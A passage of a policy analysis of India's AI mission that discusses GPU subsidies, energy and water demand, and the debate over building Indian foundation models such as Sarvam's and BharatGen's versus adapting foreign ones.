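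The latest bidding round moves more of the risk to the public. The government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and then allocate it as applications arrive. If it buys every hour on all 10,000 new chips, the total would be 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times what it had sanctioned by August, so the plan makes sense only if demand grows greatly. At the earlier average bid of Rs 115, this would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the mission's whole computing budget, although users' fees would recover some of it.

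The pool's other weakness is that its chips are scattered. A brief from the Centre for Society and Policy calls its capacity "limited and fragmented" for frontier work and recommends special zones for very large clusters. An Animesh Jain wrote the brief with two others, so the criticism probably doesn't come from an opponent of the white paper. Concentrating the chips would leave fewer for small users. If the government wants both large clusters and access for small users, it will have to decide how many chips to set aside for each.

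Singh and colleagues also object that the white paper is about sharing computing power within India and does little to secure India's position abroad. India imports nearly all its advanced chips, so another country's export controls could reduce the computing power available, however fairly India shares it. They suggest that India build bargaining power by becoming useful to the chip supply chain, for example by packaging and testing processors. This is a fair criticism of the paper's scope, though their proposal would take years to help anyone who needs a GPU now.

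### Whether the money should go to data instead

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the mission spends too much on computing, whose price falls every year regardless of what India spends. According to IMPRI, computing takes 44% of the mission's budget and the datasets platform less than 2%. The autumn's shortages weaken the argument about computing, because a team that needs chips this quarter cannot wait for prices to fall.

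Sahdev's argument about data is stronger. The Centre for Society and Policy found that many files on the government's open data portal were PDFs or poorly documented tables, which are hard to use for training. A public campaign to collect voice samples in Indian languages had produced fewer than 80,000 usable ones. Chip makers will keep improving GPUs whatever India does, but they have little reason to record speech in its smaller languages. If the aim is AI that suits a country's own languages and public systems, as Sood described it to CSIS, there is a good case for moving some money from chips to data, especially while part of the pool has too few users.

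### Power and water

Sood also mentioned at CSIS that data centres' demand for energy is growing. Jain estimates that they use about 0.5% of India's electricity and could use nearly 3% by 2030, and puts their installed capacity at about 960 megawatts (MW). However, the government's August 2026 figure was 1,575 MW, up from 375 MW in 2020, according to News Arena's *India's data centre capacity up four times as AI demand surges* (2026). Singh and colleagues cite a projection of 9,000 MW by 2030.

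The public pool accounts for little of this. If each GPU, with its server and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, 38,000 GPUs need about 53 megawatts and 100,000 would need 140. Electricity is therefore unlikely to limit the pool.

Private companies are also building data centres. Singh and colleagues expect data centres' water use to rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, mostly in cities already short of water. Developers can build without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, and the government's efficiency standards are only advisory. Jain recommends efficient cooling and hybrid power sources but proposes no binding limits.

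Electricity shortages could also limit access to computing power. Business Standard warns that larger companies may reserve data centre space and electricity even if chips become easier to buy. Smaller providers, including some that supply the public pool, could then have chips but no space or electricity to run them.

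## Building Indian AI models

Cheap GPU time lets Indian companies train their own models, but they could instead adapt models that others have built. Sood made his most specific remarks on this choice in early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model that rivalled the best American ones.

### An Indian equivalent of ChatGPT

When reporters in Indore raised worries about DeepSeek that February, Sood replied, "We should not be afraid of it." He said India had learnt many lessons from DeepSeek and should work out how to use them, though ThePrint does not report which lessons he meant. He also said India would not ban foreign models as long as they respected citizens' privacy and Indian law.

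On 11 April, at Carnegie India's technology summit, Sood promised that "India will have its own equivalent of Chat-GPT", according to Lokmat Times' *India will have its own equivalent of Chat-GPT* (2025). He gave no date and did not define "equivalent". He was describing a programme already under way, since Modi had said in Paris two months earlier that India was building its own large language model, and the IndiaAI Mission had been inviting proposals since January. Sood added that India should not copy "somebody else like Deep Seek" and should innovate in each sector.

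"It is 40 billion parameter and sector-specific," Sood continued, without making clear what "it" was. If he meant DeepSeek, the figure is close to the number of parameters active at one time but far below the total. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base of the model that caused the stir, gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The active count largely determines how much computation each token needs, and the total determines how much memory the model takes up. V3 is also a general model, not a sector-specific one. If Sood meant a planned Indian model, none of the twelve projects that the government later chose has a stated size of 40 billion parameters.

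The following month, Sood spoke to Shaastra of "technological sovereignty" in answer to a question about the future of science and researchers. His answer did not mention AI models, and the phrase is weak evidence that he was calling for India to build everything itself.

### The white paper's case for Indian models

Sood's staff made a fuller argument in March 2026 in *Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models*, which states that it is not the Office's formal position. Jain and Thakur, who prepared it, argue that a foundation model's design affects every product built on it. If a foreign model handles Marathi badly or repeats a caste stereotype, a bank chatbot or AI school tutor that depends on it may do the same. They also argue that dependence on foreign models limits India's ability to ensure transparency and pursue its own priorities.

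There is also a technical reason to build Indian models. A tokeniser designed mainly for English breaks Indian scripts into many more tokens than English. Because companies charge by the token, a Tamil speaker can pay more for the same conversation. Developers normally choose the tokeniser before training, so it is awkward to change in someone else's finished model. Ravindran and Narayanan argue in *AI models for India* that the right tokenisation method can dramatically reduce the cost of training and speed up a model's answers.

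Chariot, a start-up in the government's programme, has since put this into practice. Its tokeniser uses a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts and can represent Indian text with as few as 40% of the tokens OpenAI's needs. Chariot reports 5–8% better performance in Indian languages for the same computing power, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The gain is real but modest compared with the difference between a small model and a leading one.

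Jain and Thakur want developers to adapt large language models into small ones for farming, health, education and small businesses. Small models cost less to run and can work on local devices. They also want models for images and speech, the latter because many people in India would rather talk to a service than type. The sector models therefore depend on someone building large general models first, a step Sood did not mention in his April 2025 remarks.

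The paper is weakest on dependence. Jain and Thakur want to reduce India's "structural dependence on external providers" but never define it. A ministry might pay an American company for access to a model, download a Chinese model and run it in Delhi, or train an Indian model on imported chips. Each option leaves the ministry dependent on foreigners in a different way, and Jain and Thakur don't explain how to rank them. Experts were still asking in December 2026 whether a foreign service could count as sovereign if India controlled how it ran, according to Prokerala's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India*.

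Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up and the best known of the Indian developers, already sells something close to this. Its Token Factory service runs other companies' open models on GPUs in India. Critics said this strayed from Sarvam's purpose of building Indian models. In *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Kanchwala reports co-founder Pratyush Kumar's reply that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country. Customers get local control of their data, but the models' original developers still decide what goes into the next version and whether to release it.

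### Who pays for them

The government held a competition to choose who would build Indian AI models. It had received 506 proposals by April 2025. It picked four teams in the first round and eight more that September. Their planned models range from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

Sarvam received a 40% discount on GPU time. Kumar says the government paid the subsidy to cloud providers and gave Sarvam no money directly. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Sarvam has raised most of the money it needs privately, about $349 million since 2023. The American chip maker Nvidia invested $75 million of this, and so owns part of India's leading "sovereign" AI company.

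BharatGen, which began at IIT Bombay in 2024, relies much more on the state than Sarvam does. The IndiaAI Mission allocated it Rs 988.6 crore (roughly $110 million), and the Department of Science and Technology has also funded it, according to Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*. Public money makes more sense for languages with few paying customers, because Sarvam's investors will presumably want it to prioritize revenue.

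A government committee has proposed a blanket licence that would let AI developers train on any content they can lawfully access. They would owe royalties only once they sold a product, at rates set by a government-appointed committee. The licence would spare small companies from negotiating with thousands of publishers.

The government may also guarantee some demand for Indian models. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that officials might tell critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models entirely. Foreign models would still be allowed in India, so this does not contradict what Sood said in Indore. But Sood had proposed judging models by their conduct, and this policy would exclude them because of their origin. It would also prevent those departments from switching to foreign models if the Indian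 ones were poor.

### The case for adapting other people's models

Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys who led the creation of India's digital identity system, has championed the country as the world's AI "use-case capital", according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026). This approach makes economic sense. General models are expensive to train and soon outdated, and foreign developers give capable ones away. Those developers are much less likely to build a crop-advice line in Odia or connect a model to a state's pension records. If India spends its limited money on such applications, it gets services it is unlikely to get elsewhere, and it can replace the underlying model whenever a better one appears.

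In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, Aneja (2026) accepts that India depends heavily on a few American labs but thinks this becomes a problem only when India cannot negotiate the terms. She proposes using the state's buying power. Before a department bought a system, the supplier would have to show through independent tests that the system worked in the relevant Indian languages and was safe where the department planned to use it. High-stakes systems would need monitoring afterwards.

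This is a better purchasing rule than nationality, because it would also rule out a bad Indian model. But the tests are immature. Aneja cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, only 16% of which used rigorous methods to compare performance. India has its own tests, including one that covers 42 subjects in 11 Indian languages. Jain and Thakur describe it and many others, but don't report scores for any of the models they list.

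Ravindran, who led the redrafting of the AI Governance Guidelines, and Narayanan take a middle position. They think India should build foundation models for national security, healthcare and governance, and rely on global ones in less sensitive fields. They also see an immediate opportunity in small specialised models, though they accept that these often reason less well than large ones.

### The case for frontier capacity

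Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, says India could become a "digital colony". He compares sending Indian users' data abroad and buying back AI services with the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). The comparison mostly supports keeping data in India, which is also possible with a foreign open model running on Indian servers, as in Sarvam's own Token Factory.

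Raghavan also argues that small models cannot handle coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules or additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and this argument is harder to answer. Sarvam plans a model with more than a trillion parameters for these fields. If Raghavan is right, a country with only sector-specific models will have to buy its most valuable AI abroad or go without.

Rishi Bal, who runs BharatGen, argues that even a country that wants small models should build large ones first. Developers can train a small model on a large one's outputs, a method called distillation, and usually get a better result than by training the small model without them. In Outlook Business' *Indian AI Models Critical for Strategic, Cultural Reasons*, Bal said that reasoning starts to appear at around 100 billion parameters. That threshold looks out of date, since Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model has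 a reasoning mode. The point about distillation still holds, but the large model need not be Indian. Ravindran and Narayanan expect Indian developers to start from global models.

Raghavan and Bal both run organisations that would receive the money, which is a reason to check their claims. They also know more than most people about training a model in India.

### Small models and foreign access

Much of the disagreement is about which jobs India needs AI to do. A small model that understands spoken Bengali may be all an insurer needs to answer questions about a policy. Finding flaws in a bank's software before an attacker does requires a model nearly as good as the best in the world, because the attacker may be using the best one. Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which can find unknown vulnerabilities across whole operating systems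 without human help. No number of farming and health models will provide a comparable ability. Sector models can therefore meet much of the public demand that Sood and his staff describe, but not the hardest security needs.

The disagreement also depends on whether India can rely on access to foreign models, and events in 2026 favoured Raghavan's position. Business Today wrote in June that a US restriction on access to advanced AI had made his warnings more credible. Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026) refers to President Trump's announcement about limiting other countries' access to Anthropic's new products. An Indian hospital that rents such a model could lose access because of a US decision unrelated to India.

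Open models are a partial answer. Their developers can stop publishing new models, but nobody can switch off a copy already running in Hyderabad. Srinivasan (2026) argues in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* that India needn't win the model race but should be a country that "cannot be switched off". For most public services, stored open models and enough Indian GPUs to run them would probably achieve that at far less cost than a frontier programme. The case for an Indian frontier model is strongest for work that only the newest closed models can do, because stored open models would not help with it.

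An Indian frontier model would remove one of India's dependencies in AI, but it would still run on foreign chips. Maya Sherman, an AI policy researcher interviewed by Shaastra, says no country is yet fully sovereign in AI and that states manage their dependencies instead.

### What India had built by late 2026

Taken literally, Sood's promise came true within a year. In February 2026 Sarvam AI released two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it says it trained entirely in India on the IndiaAI Mission's computing power. The larger model, which runs the general AI assistant Indus, follows Sood's April advice against copying less closely than his February advice to learn from DeepSeek. Like DeepSeek's V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, though about a sixth of V3's total size, and it saves memory with multi-head latent attention, a technique that DeepSeek introduced.

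The first version did well on some tests, scoring 88.3 on AIME 25, a set of American competition mathematics problems, according to Sarvam AI. It did much worse on the broader index in Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), where it scored 18 and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 12. Sarvam's earlier model, adapted from one by the French company Mistral, scored 8. The higher scores are only weak evidence in favour of training from scratch, because the earlier model was smaller and built on a small base model.

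On 22 November, Sarvam released a version that scored much higher on the company's own tests. Its average across eight benchmarks for conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its Indian-language score from 30.1 to 79.1, according to *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). The second increase also shows how much the February model could still improve in the languages it was meant for. Sarvam AI lists English and ten Indian languages for the new version, fewer than half of the 22 that India's constitution recognises. A compressed copy runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a government office could run it on its own premises.

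Kanchwala reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 on the same eight benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 66.3. Sarvam has therefore caught up with good cheap models. It places its own model in this "Flash-Lite" class, well below Google's and OpenAI's strongest models. An unnamed official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not name the models or the test. Raghavan's list of work that must wait for a trillion-parameter model suggests a wider gap.

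That model will be hard to build. Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000, but even 10,000 is at the low end of what a frontier training run uses.

BharatGen's Param2 model covers 22 Indian languages and English but has only 17 billion parameters, far below the trillion BharatGen plans and also below the 100 billion at which Bal expects reasoning to appear. Kanchwala gives no test results or user numbers for Param2, and BharatGen is only now moving from building models to deploying them. Chariot's language model is smaller, with about 11 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active. It also comes in versions small enough for laptops and phones, according to Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. Soket and ZenteiQ have also released models, while officials expect several of the other chosen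 companies to take another 12 to 15 months.

Sood's promise looks weakest on popularity. By May 2026, ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India and Gemini had 229 million, according to Dhruvaraj. Indians spent about Rs 113 crore on ChatGPT between April and June, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the entire previous financial year. Sarvam has done better with institutions. It handles more than two million conversations a day, and its technology provides voice services in ten languages for the national identity system. SBI Life is introducing Sarvam's conversational agents for 80 million insurance customers.
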